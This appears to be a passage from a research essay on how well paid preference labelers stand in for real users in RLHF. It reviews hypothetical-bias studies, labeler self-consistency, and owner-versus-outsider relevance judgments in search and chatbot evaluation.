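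The effect of practice shows that even "real" willingness to pay depends on how researchers measure it, so it should not be treated as fixed. In 16 of the 115 comparisons, people paid more than they had said they would.

The bias was about 9% larger when the same people answered both the hypothetical and the real question than when researchers compared separate groups. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people contrast the two questions when they see similar ones under different conditions. This complicates the clean test for labelers, in which the same person chooses twice, because the first judgment could affect the second. Randomly assigning each person to one condition avoids this problem but requires more participants.

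*How Do Consumer Characteristics Affect the Bias in Measuring Willingness to Pay* reports that hypothetical answers about new products were more accurate among people who could judge how useful the product would be to them and wanted to buy it. Innovators and people who knew the product category well were relatively more biased. Hiring labelers with a relevant degree, as the HelpSteer3 project did for scientific requests, brings in people who know the field but does not make them want the answer.

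Results from choice experiments outside marketing are less consistent. In a later version of their review, Haghani and his coauthors write that differing definitions of hypothetical bias have prevented researchers from measuring it consistently. Of the more than 7,000 publications on choice experiments that they identified, only 2.7% had a link to hypothetical bias or external validity. They conclude that the bias is undeniable but that choice experiments can still represent real preferences.

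### Warnings, certainty questions and scoring rules

Real stakes cost money and are impossible for products that don't exist yet, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to reduce hypothetical bias. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 56 tests of these methods in choice experiments and judged them effective overall, though results varied somewhat.

Only about half of those tests compared the corrected answers with a more realistic benchmark. The rest compared two hypothetical surveys, one with the remedy and one without, and counted lower willingness to pay as a success. That method is risky because many people will name lower prices after reading that respondents usually name prices that are too high, whether or not they were exaggerating before.

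The most common remedy for hypothetical bias is a "cheap talk" script, in which the researcher describes the bias, suggests reasons for it, and asks respondents to choose as they would in real life. Tests that compared the results with real choices were mixed. According to Haghani and colleagues, Chowdhury and colleagues (2011) found that a script reduced the bias in food choices but didn't eliminate it. Moser and colleagues (2013) compared hypothetical choices of apple products with a field experiment, and for most product features the script's effect on the bias was too small to distinguish from chance. Silva and colleagues (2012) found that the script worked only for people who considered the task easy. List and colleagues (2006) found that it worked for public goods but might make people's choices less consistent.

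Writing such a script requires knowing the direction of the error. Researchers can warn shoppers that people tend to overstate what they would pay, but a developer who wanted to warn labelers would first have to find out whether they give too much weight to length, accuracy or tone.

Another remedy is to ask people how certain they are of each choice and then correct for uncertain answers. This method began with surveys that ask about a single amount. Champ and colleagues (1997) found that people promised far more in donations than others really gave, but that the difference disappeared among those who were very certain of their answer. Results from choice experiments are less consistent. Dekker and colleagues (2016) studied choices about flood protection and found that uncertain people chose more randomly. But correcting for uncertainty raised their estimate of willingness to pay, which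 would increase the bias if people were already overstating it. Haghani and colleagues report no consensus on how to make the correction, and cite work by Beck and colleagues (2016) in which the wrong method could increase the bias.

Labeling projects already collect something similar to certainty ratings when they ask whether a response is slightly or much better, but strength of preference is different from certainty. A labeler can be sure that one response is slightly better, or suspect that it is much better without having checked the facts. Both kinds of rating may help estimate choice scale, but they don't show whether the labeler's weights match the user's.

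In "honesty priming", participants unscramble sentences containing words related to honesty before they take the survey. De-Magistris and colleagues (2013) found that this brought hypothetical food choices into line with choices that had real consequences. Howard and colleagues (2017) found no significant effect on choices about environmental policy, online or face to face, and noticed that any influence weakened as people moved through the choice tasks. If the effect fades within one survey, priming would be of little use for annotation jobs that last weeks.

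Other remedies pay people for answers that nobody can check. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict what share of people will give each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and also earn points if their own answer turns out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. That second part of the score is

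ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of people prefer response A, but the average prediction was 20%. Those who chose A score ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If 70% prefer B and the average prediction was 80%, those who chose B score ln(0.875), or about −0.13.

The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. If so, someone who prefers A will tend to give a higher estimate of A's popularity than someone who prefers B, and will therefore expect the group to underestimate it. The honest answer then has the best expected score, even for people who know they are in the minority. Participants don't need to understand the mathematics, because researchers can tell them that truthful answers earn the most.

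*Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) proposed a simpler payment rule. Each respondent answers a question and also does a second task with a checkable result, such as predicting other people's answers. Their pay depends partly on their own result in that task and partly on the average result of everyone who gave the same answer to the question. If people with different tastes also make different predictions, respondents will expect those who share their taste to predict best, so they will expect to earn the most by answering honestly and being grouped with them.

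There is little practical evidence for these scoring rules. Haghani and colleagues found very few applications of truth-serum methods in choice experiments. In a survey about single amounts, Barrage and Lee (2010) found that the truth serum removed the bias for only one of the goods tested, and a warning script did no better. Telling respondents that their answers would have consequences brought those answers into line with real payments. Weaver and Prelec (2013) had more success with the truth serum, which outperformed asking people to swear an oath. Even a perfect scoring rule would get labelers to report only their own preferences, not the user's.

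### Comparisons without a price

Most of the measured bias concerns amounts of money, which labelers never state. The shift in the weight people give to price doesn't carry over directly either, because the responses cost the labeler the same. Conjoint analysis has a poor record on prices, possibly because people compare options with each other and neglect their absolute value. That tendency does little harm in labeling, where the task is to compare options.

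The standard survey in the food-processor experiment suggests that stakes help less when people cannot decline to buy. Stakes raised the hit rate from 23% to 37% for the final choice, which included "none of these", but only from 19% to 26% and from 26% to 34% for the two choices that forced people to take one of the processors. With just over 100 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if part of the hypothetical error lies in deciding whether to buy at all. The gains of 7 or 8 points in the forced choices must have another source. They may still come from price, because the processors did not all cost the same.

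*Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* (Hascher, Desai and Krajbich, 2021) found that ratings of how much people liked each food, given with nothing at stake, predicted their food choices better than willingness to pay did. This was true even though people had an incentive to state their willingness to pay truthfully. A likely reason is that willingness to pay also depends on how people feel about spending money, which plays no part in a choice between two foods.

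This result shows that a question without stakes can work better than one with stakes if it is more suitable, and a labeler's question resembles a liking rating more than a price. The result is consistent with the restaurant experiment, which asked the same kind of question with and without stakes. But people who rate snacks know their own taste and have usually eaten something similar, while a labeler who judges code for a stranger's project has no such experience.

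The evidence about attention applies more directly to labelers because it doesn't depend on price. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues cite work by Meißner and colleagues (2016) showing that people with something at stake look more closely at features that matter less to them. Without stakes, people may choose by one or two prominent features and ignore the rest. In the choice model, a feature that someone never looks at has zero weight in that choice, however much they would care about it later. In the same way, a labeler who compares two long answers by their opening paragraphs could miss an error near the end, and the reward model would learn to penalize such errors too little.

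Repetition can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues (2022) found that people who answer many similar conjoint questions develop shortcuts suited to the task, so their later answers do little to improve predictions. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues mostly saw the same pattern in their standard surveys, where additional choices eventually stopped improving predictions and sometimes made them worse. Real stakes did not reliably prevent this. Those surveys contained at most about 17 choices, whereas InstructGPT's labelers each ranked responses to an average of about 830 requests.

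## How consistently labelers answer the same question

To compare labelers with users, we first need to know how often labelers agree with themselves. If a labeler prefers response A on Monday and response B on Thursday, one of those choices must differ from the user's, even if the labeler and the user have the same tastes. Part of any measured gap between labelers and users is therefore noise. Repeat tests, in which the same person judges the same pair twice, show how much noise to expect.

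### The noise ceiling

Suppose a labeler picks A with probability p each time a particular pair comes up. Two choices match if both are A or both are B, so the repeat agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 80%, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. A user with the same tastes and consistency also picks A 80% of the time, so the labeler and the user also agree 68% of the time. If a study found 65% agreement between labelers and users with this level of consistency, inconsistency alone would account for 32 of the 35 points of disagreement.

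The ceiling is higher if users are more consistent than labelers. If R₁ is the labelers' repeat agreement over a set of pairs and R₂ is the users', the expected agreement between one labeler and one user is at most

1/2 + 1/2 × √((2R₁ − 1) × (2R₂ − 1))

If labelers repeat their own choices 68% of the time and users repeat theirs 90% of the time, the two groups can agree with each other at most 77% of the time. Even if users never changed their minds, the limit would be 80%. The formula assumes that people must pick one of the two responses and don't remember their earlier answers. If they do remember, their measured repeat agreement will be too high, and so will the limit.

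Asking more people reduces noise. If five labelers each pick A 80% of the time, their majority picks A 94% of the time and agrees with the majority of five similar users 89% of the time. But a larger panel doesn't remove a difference in tastes. If each labeler picked A only 40% of the time while each user still picked it 80% of the time, one labeler and one user would agree 44% of the time, and the two majorities would agree only 34% of the time.

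### Repeat tests

In preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same pair twice. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like responses that use a chatbot's stored memories about them. Prolific participants earned $14 an hour comparing answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Ten of them returned three days later and judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

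Labelers who judged the same comparison twice preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called that response much better (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 where they had first called it slightly better (58.6%).

The margin of error on the 68% is at least 11 points either way, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change, so some of the 24 mismatches may not be reversals. However, the researchers had selected pairs in which using memories made a substantial difference, so the texts weren't near-identical.

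The researchers trained a reward model that predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which they described as approaching the 73.9% repeat agreement. But a model that always makes the same prediction for the same pair can exceed repeat agreement. Putting 73.9% and 100% into the formula above gives a limit of 85%.

Larger repeat tests exist for moral judgments. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On pairs that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual choice about 10% to 18% of the time. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants in the second study did so at most 1% of the time. They also had to confirm every choice in that study and went back less than 2% of the time, so accidental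 choices probably explain few of the changes.

The same behavior gives a lower departure rate than mismatch rate. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time departs from it 14% of the time, but their answers on two random occasions differ 24% of the time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Average departure rates ranged from 6% to 20%, with more changes on pairs with difficult trade-offs. The researchers argue that this pattern is not just random noise, but the Bradley-Terry model also predicts more switching when two options are nearly equal. Statistical models of the same person's choices agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which is better evidence of real change, although the relationship was weak.

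Some participants also relied on fewer patient features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could reflect fatigue, which a developer should ignore, or a more settled view, which a developer should learn from. A developer can't tell which it is from the choices alone.

People can answer consistently when the question is easier to define. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. When they saw a pair again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale.

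### Answers without a settled preference

An inconsistent labeler may have a weak preference, or none. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) place labelers' answers on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which contain no information about what the person values, to genuine preferences. The idea of non-attitudes comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no opinion.

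Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI replies in conversations. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply to the same message differed by at least 15 points, and sorted the cases into four types.

| Type | What the answer reflects | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task requires an answer | A polite greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
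| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention or confusion about the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

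They propose four checks: repeat a question, reword it, reverse the order of the options, and ask several questions about the same value. An answer that changes on repetition suggests a non-attitude, meaning the labeler has no real opinion. An answer that changes after rewording suggests a constructed preference, one formed while answering. Sensitivity to order suggests that the labeler is making only the minimum effort. Conflicting answers to related questions suggest that the labeler has no coherent position or is still undecided. None of the checks detects a labeler who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the user wants emotional support.

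The PRISM results show that large inconsistencies occur, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected the cases in the table for being inconsistent. They started with 683 similar pairs, of which 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of the 136 involved the same reply, and people can reasonably score different replies differently. Of those 65, the table includes the 44 that also involved the same model. The table's labels are the researchers' interpretations, based partly on whether they thought anyone could have a preference about such content.

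A labeler's scores can also change even when their preference doesn't. Someone who gives a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next may be using the scale differently, yet prefer that greeting to a rude one both times.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful requests to an AI would be. It has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of differently worded requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. The rate was 24% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but only 5% for two harmless questions about executives' education. One person rated one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference.

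### Errors that point in one direction

Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it, as a low choice scale does. If 80% of accurate labels favor A and 30% of all labels are then flipped at random, A still receives 62%. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in several preference datasets and found that reward models lost little accuracy even when many labels were flipped. The models did become less confident, and their predictions moved toward 50%.

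Random errors can still do harm later in training. In simulations for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a toolkit for testing methods that learn from human feedback, researchers generated several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. When the simulated labels had no added noise, results kept improving as researchers chose from more responses. Noise in the labels caused most of the "overoptimization", where pushing for higher reward eventually makes responses worse.

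Directional errors are more serious because, like wrong weights, they don't average out. If 55% of accurate marks favor A, but a fifth of marks come from labelers whose chance of choosing A is 30 percentage points too low, only 49% of the recorded marks favor A.

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues report that the people they call more inconsistent tended to rate requests as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65). To measure inconsistency, they grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A higher ratio counts as more inconsistent, and a ratio of 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random.

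According to the paper, filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6% of requests and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Both figures need qualification. The 13.2 points are the difference in mean ratings between the more and less consistent halves of annotators, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

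The flips come from simulated panels of five people. An appendix reports that 17 labels flipped when the panels contained only the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 when they contained only the less consistent half. Together these would be 18.7% of 150 requests, so the headline figure may combine them, while the 17 alone would be about 11%. Some borderline labels would also flip with a random half of the annotators.

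Filtering could also remove valid opinions. The ratio compares ratings of different requests within a theme, not repeated ratings of the same request. A labeler who rates an ordinary privacy question 10 and a request for help with stalking 90 is drawing a sensible distinction, but looks less consistent than one who rates both 90. The filter may therefore favor strict labelers over careful ones, which would widen the gap between labelers and users if users are more permissive than the remaining labelers. The researchers acknowledge that filtering may discard valid information, and leave open whether it improves reward models. They suggest giving inconsistent answers less weight as a gentler option.

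### Working conditions as a possible cause

If many labelers work under the same conditions, their judgments might shift in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material could make labelers favor responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They have no direct evidence that this has happened in preference annotation, and the evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling.

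Averaging many labels might not remove a shift caused by labelers' stress. If stress affects a fraction f of the labels and changes the chance of choosing a comforting response by δ, the overall preference changes by f × δ. In an invented example where stress affects 20% of labels and raises that chance by 15 percentage points, support for the comforting response would rise from 50% to 53%. A change of 3 points on one pair is small, but if it occurred on every conversation about grief or loneliness, further training could amplify it.

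The hypothesis makes several testable predictions:

- Labelers should favor validating responses more as they see more distressing content.
- The effect on models should be strongest for requests about distress and weak for ordinary factual questions.
- Models trained with labelers who worked under different conditions should differ most on requests about distress.
- Affected models should spend more of a response validating feelings before they suggest help, and should refuse less often in ambiguous crisis conversations.

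Only the first prediction concerns labelers directly, and testing it requires companies' records of what each labeler saw and chose over time. If preferences stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes in guidelines, the hypothesis would be weaker. A warm tone in the finished model would be poor evidence, because the developer may have wanted it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose a pilot study on public models, but it would test only whether their measures of tone work, not whether labelers' stress had any effect.

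Showing labelers the same pair twice could provide a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A company could randomly place the repeats before or after distressing material and check whether labelers' choices moved toward comforting responses.

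### Whether users are more consistent

Users may be just as inconsistent as labelers. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions and still repeated their earlier choices only 68% of the time. But they were paid and were looking back at old questions, so people who need an answer now may behave differently. Researchers would have to give both groups the same repeat test to set a noise ceiling for a labeler-user comparison.

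None of these studies varies whether a choice has consequences, so they don't show whether labelers would be more consistent if they had to use the response they picked. Real stakes did not clearly make choices more consistent in the consumer experiments.

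## The person who asked compared with an outside judge

Repeat tests compare labelers' choices with their own earlier choices. To find out whether labelers choose as users would, researchers need both the person who asked and an outsider to judge the same responses. Search-engine companies, which also pay people to judge results for strangers' queries, faced this problem before chatbot developers did.

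### Search queries and their owners

The cleanest test is *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013). The researchers invited a large pool of paid judges in the United States to contribute searches from their own Google histories that they had made for personal reasons. Seven rounds of invitations over 19 weeks brought in 23,530 queries, and the researchers used subsets in six experiments.

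In each experiment, judges saw a query and two sets of ten results side by side. They picked the set they would prefer if they were the user, or said they had no preference. Each query went to its owner and five other people picked at random from the same pool. The screen did not mark a judge's own queries, so owners could recognize them only from memory.

For the first five experiments, the researchers needed pairs of result sets in which one was known to be better. They assumed that Google's order is better on average than any rearrangement of it, and made the worse set by moving or replacing results. The last two columns of the table give the number of judgments needed to show, with 95% confidence, that people prefer the better set.

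| Experiment | Better set | Worse set | Owners needed | Outsiders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's 1st and 12th–20th results | 1st and 42nd–50th results | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | Top ten | Top ten with two high results and two low ones swapped | 191 | 322 |
| 3 | Top ten | 11th and 12th results inserted near the top | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 1st and 12th–20th results | The same, with the 21st result inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
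| 5 | Top ten for a long query | Top ten for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

Choosing the better set scored +1, having no preference scored 0, and choosing the worse set scored −1. Owners averaged higher in all five experiments, by 0.003 to 0.049. The difference was statistically significant in Experiments 1, 2 and 5 but not in 3 and 4.

The difference was around 0.04 in Experiments 1 and 5. In Experiment 1, owners mainly said "no preference" less often, so this means about 4 in 100 more of them picked the better set. In Experiment 5, owners picked the worse set less often, and 2 in 100 switching from the worse set to the better one would produce the same difference.

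Small differences can still greatly reduce the number of judgments a study needs, because that number is proportional to 1/(average score)². If outsiders average 0.10 and owners 0.14, a study needs only (0.10/0.14)², or 51%, as many owners as outsiders. If the averages are 0.37 and 0.41, it needs 81% as many. Ownership therefore matters most when the two sides are close in quality.

Experiment 6 tested a real change that Google was considering, so nobody knew which side was better. Paid judges in earlier tests had rated the change fairly negatively, while live traffic measurements were much closer to neutral. In the experiment, outsiders again rated it negatively and owners were close to neutral, and the difference was statistically significant.

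In Experiment 6 the outsiders scored further from zero than the owners, which carelessness alone would not produce. An outsider with the owner's tastes and a lower choice scale would score closer to zero, as outsiders did in the first five experiments. The result suggests that the outsiders gave weight to something that mattered less to the owners. But Chouldechova and Mease could not describe the change or publish the traffic data, and they concede that readers therefore have little reason to find this example convincing.

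The study isolates the effect of ownership unusually well because owners and outsiders came from the same pool, followed the same instructions and did the same paid work. Neither group was going to use the results, since the owners had made their searches earlier. The study therefore shows the effect of judging someone else's request, but not how owners would choose if they still needed the answer.

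Two features of the design could have exaggerated that effect. Owners had seen Google's results before, and in Experiments 2, 3 and 5 the better set was Google's actual top ten, which they might have remembered. The researchers designed Experiment 1 to avoid this problem, and owners still did better in it. Owners may also have known which page had solved their problem, an advantage that a user choosing between two new responses would not have.

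### Rankings that survive disagreement

An older line of research seems to show that it hardly matters whether the judge is the person who asked. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search systems on shared sets of topics and documents. Usually one person writes a topic and judges which documents are relevant to it. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) examined what happens when other people judge the same documents. According to a slide from NIST, 14 judges took part in the first experiment and produced three independent sets of judgments for each topic, one from the topic's main judge and two from others.

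The judges in Voorhees's study often disagreed about which documents were relevant. When at least one of two judges considered a document relevant, both did only 36% of the time, according to Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. Yet replacing one judge's decisions with another's barely changed the ranking of the search systems.

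Agreement between rankings is usually measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Parry and colleagues give a τ of 0.89 for Voorhees's study, while *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) cites 0.94. If there are no ties, these values mean that about 95% and 97% of pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings, since that share is (1 + τ)/2.

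Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, separated the effect of having written a topic from that of expertise by comparing three groups of judges. "Gold" judges were task experts who had written the topics, "silver" judges were experts who had not written them, and "bronze" judges were not experts and had not written them. Agreement among the three groups was low. According to Chouldechova and Mease, gold judges agreed more with silver than with bronze judges, so expertise can partly make up for not having written the topic. Changing the judges changed the systems' scores and rankings slightly but consistently.

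Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's test with newer search systems. Eight academics in the field judged results for 43 queries from Bing's logs, two to each query. Overlap with the original judgments was only 0.15, partly because the judges used four grades of relevance. When the researchers reduced these to "relevant" and "not relevant", overlap was 0.45 to 0.48. The ranking of systems again changed little, with a τ of about 0.90. But strangers had written the queries, so both the original and the new judges were outsiders. The study shows that one outsider can often replace another in ranking systems, which may not hold when an outsider replaces the person who asked.

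These findings are compatible with Google's. In Google's first five experiments, outsiders also preferred the better set on average, though less strongly than the people who wrote the queries. TREC compares dozens of systems, many of which differ a good deal in quality, whereas Chouldechova and Mease tested small changes to one search engine, where a weaker preference is easy to miss. In addition, the people who wrote the TREC topics did so for a test and may never have needed the answers.

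### What the request leaves out

Many outside judges do badly because they have to guess what the person who asked wanted. Parry and colleagues asked their judges to write down how they understood each query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one judge imagined someone who wanted to know how the condition would affect a sibling. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the definitions and needed only the connection between the two conditions. The second judge rejected nearly every document. Both readings were reasonable, but the judges' agreement was close to chance.

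A fuller description might prevent such mistakes. In *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* (Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues, 2016), 20 people, mostly students and staff at the University of Sheffield, each described two searches they were about to do or had just done. For each search, they wrote one sentence about what they were looking for and explained why they wanted it and what would make a page relevant. Each person then judged 15 pages per search for their own two searches and four of other people's. For 16 of the searches, five outsiders judged the same pages as the searcher.

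Owners and outsiders agreed on 79% of judgments, and the overlap was 0.61, well above the figures from TREC. They agreed on 84% of judgments for questions with a single answer, such as the year a building opened, and 75% for open questions, such as the causes of the 2008 recession. Travel plans and emails are more like the open questions.

The outsiders were still at a disadvantage. On seven-point scales, owners rated their knowledge of the topic at 5.3 and their interest at 5.5 on average, compared with 2.1 and 3.5 for outsiders. Outsiders took longer per word, were less confident, and reopened the topic description more often, in 162 of 1,200 judgments (13.5%) compared with 24 of 600 (4%) for owners. One participant had so little interest in a topic that it was "hard to care whether a document was relevant or not". But outsiders who reported more knowledge or interest did not agree with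 owners significantly more often.

Adding more outsiders did not help either. The majority vote of five outsiders matched the owner on 79% of pages, the same rate as individual outsiders. If their mistakes had been independent and random, the majority should have done better. Some of the remaining disagreement must therefore come from errors the outsiders shared or from the owners' inconsistency. Some owners rejected pages that told them nothing new, which an outsider could not have known. One owner wondered whether to judge by the written criteria or by what had been useful.

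The study had no group that judged the same pages without the descriptions, so it cannot show how much the descriptions helped. But a preference-annotation project could try the same idea with little effort. When users agree to share their requests, the project could ask them to add a sentence about what the answer is for. For the Lisbon plan, the user might mention the nap at one o'clock.

### Testing labelers against real searchers

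In a larger comparison, Thomas and colleagues measured how well several kinds of judge predicted the preferences of the people who had made the searches on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Employees and contractors doing their normal searching, and members of the public who gave feedback, tagged results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time they needed the information. The collection contained about 2.5 million pairs of a preferred and a less preferred result, from about 50 countries.

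Each kind of judge then scored results, and the researchers counted how often the preferred result received the higher score. They reported accuracy and cost relative to those of a typical crowd worker, a contractor with little training for the task.

| Judge | Accuracy compared with a typical crowd worker | Cost compared with a typical crowd worker |
|---|---|---|
| Best crowd workers, with training and close oversight | +19% | 5 times |
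| Microsoft employees who worked on search metrics | +24% | 8 times |
| GPT-4 with the best instructions the team found | +28% | 1/20 |

All of these judges were outsiders, so the differences among them cannot come from ownership. Selection, training and instructions evidently matter a lot. The team did not publish the typical worker's accuracy, so we cannot tell how far even the best outsiders were from perfect agreement. Employees may also have had an advantage because some of the searchers were their colleagues. The searchers' labels reflect ownership, a real need and fresh memory together, so this comparison separates causes less well than the Google experiments do.

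Thomas and colleagues use a small set of labels from the searchers themselves to choose among labeling methods, which is a form of calibration. The method that agrees best with those labels is then used to label everything else. This can correct mistakes that labelers share. For example, labelers may not understand that some people type a company's name because they want to visit its website.

The team showed the value of calibration on TREC documents, each judged by the person who wrote the topic. They reworded one set of instructions for GPT-4 in 42 ways. GPT-4's agreement with the topic writers ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could not tell from reading the versions which would work best.

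They then checked whether the best version on one set of documents would also do well on another. They split 3,000 documents in half at random 1,000 times, each time picking the best version on one half and testing it on the other. The chosen version beat the original wording in 989 trials. So 1,500 labels were enough to choose safely between instructions, though far too few to train a ranking system from scratch.

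A chatbot developer could calibrate human labelers in the same way, by testing two versions of the guidelines on pairs that request owners have already judged. With 1,000 such pairs, an agreement rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The developer could also use owners' choices, instead of an earlier reward model, to set the reference answers for golden questions, if it kept only pairs on which owners' preferences were strong and stable.

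Owners' labels are hard to collect. Chouldechova and Mease point out that a company can't trace the people behind old queries and ask them to judge results. If it recruits owners instead, some leave, and it can no longer get owners' labels for their queries. The queries may also be unusual. Those in the Google study had about half as many spelling mistakes as ordinary queries, perhaps because people chose the corrected version from their history.

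Thomas and colleagues warn that distracting captions and unreliable pages can also mislead searchers when they judge results for their own queries, so Microsoft staff review the labels. The labels also came with descriptions of what the searcher needed, and the researchers expect GPT-4 to be less accurate on ordinary queries without such descriptions.

### Taking part in a conversation and reading it

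A search query is short and returns separate pages, whereas in a conversation the user's reaction to one reply affects their next message. An outsider sees only the finished transcript. Studies of this difference mostly concern systems that are now obsolete.

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, started from 1,920 conversations between paid participants and four chatbots meant to show empathy. Each participant received an emotion and a situation to act out, talked with the bots about it, and then rated them. In October 2023, the researchers hired crowd workers to read the same conversations and answer the same questions, with three readers for each task.

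For individual conversations, the readers' overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with the participants'. Across systems, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was 0.97. The Spearman correlation, which uses only their order, was 0.61 and not statistically significant.

One very good or very bad system can produce a high Pearson correlation alongside a low Spearman correlation. Suppose participants give four bots average scores of 2.5, 2.4, 2.3 and 1.2, and readers give them 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 1.5. Both groups score the last bot far below the others, so the Pearson correlation is 0.94. But the readers rank the other three in the reverse order, so the Spearman correlation is only 0.2.

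The real readers similarly could separate only one bot clearly from the rest, while the participants' ratings showed finer differences. Participants also rated bots differently in happy and sad situations, and the size of the difference varied by bot. The readers' ratings showed neither pattern.

Much of the low correlation is noise. The readers barely agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11 for the overall rating, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If alpha is treated as the reliability r of one reader, the average of three readers has a reliability of

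3r / (1 + 2r) = 0.33 / 1.22 = 0.27

Such an average has a reliability of 0.27, so its correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of that, 0.52. A correlation of 0.32 is therefore not as weak as it looks. The limit would be even lower if the participants' ratings were also unreliable.

GPT-4 rated the transcripts using detailed instructions, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the participants' ratings. The transcripts therefore contained more information about the participants' reactions than the human readers' ratings captured. Better instructions or more careful reading might have brought the readers' ratings somewhat closer to the participants'. The participants were also acting out a situation that someone else had given them, so neither group had a request of its own, and the study compares taking part in a conversation with reading it.

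#### Real questions and impatient users

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022), users asked their own questions. Over 45 days, 51 people at a university held 1,131 conversations with what looked like a search assistant, but 25 other people were searching the web and writing the replies. Users rated each reply and each conversation from 0 to 4. Nine outsiders, in groups of three, later rated them on the same scale, trying to put themselves in the user's place.

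On whole conversations, the outsiders' median rating exactly matched the user's in 33% of cases, or 62% when the researchers merged the two highest grades. People evidently differed in how they used the top of the scale, which matters less in preference annotation because labelers compare responses directly. To make the results more comparable, the researchers also checked whether outsiders ranked two conversations with the same user in the same order as the user did, and they did in 71% to 77% of cases, depending on how the researchers combined the three outsiders' ratings.

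Discussion made the outside judges agree more with each other but hardly brought them closer to users. When they disagreed, they first reconsidered on their own and then saw each other's ratings. Agreement among them rose from slightly below chance to a κ of 0.40. Exact agreement with the user's rating of the conversation rose only from 33% to 36%, and the share of pairs they ranked in the same order as the user fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. For single replies, that share rose slightly.

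The majority was not a reliable guide either. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", the three outsiders sometimes split two to one, and in 36% of those conversations the user agreed with the one in the minority. A filter like HelpSteer3's, which kept the three closest marks for each pair, may therefore remove the mark that matches the user's.

The researchers then looked at 33 conversations in which the user's rating and the outsiders' differed by at least two points. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them. Length was the most common explanation. Eight users found the replies too short to be useful and three found them too long, while the outsiders marked down two other conversations for short replies. Eight users gave no reason. Two complained that replies took too long to arrive, a delay the outsiders did not experience.

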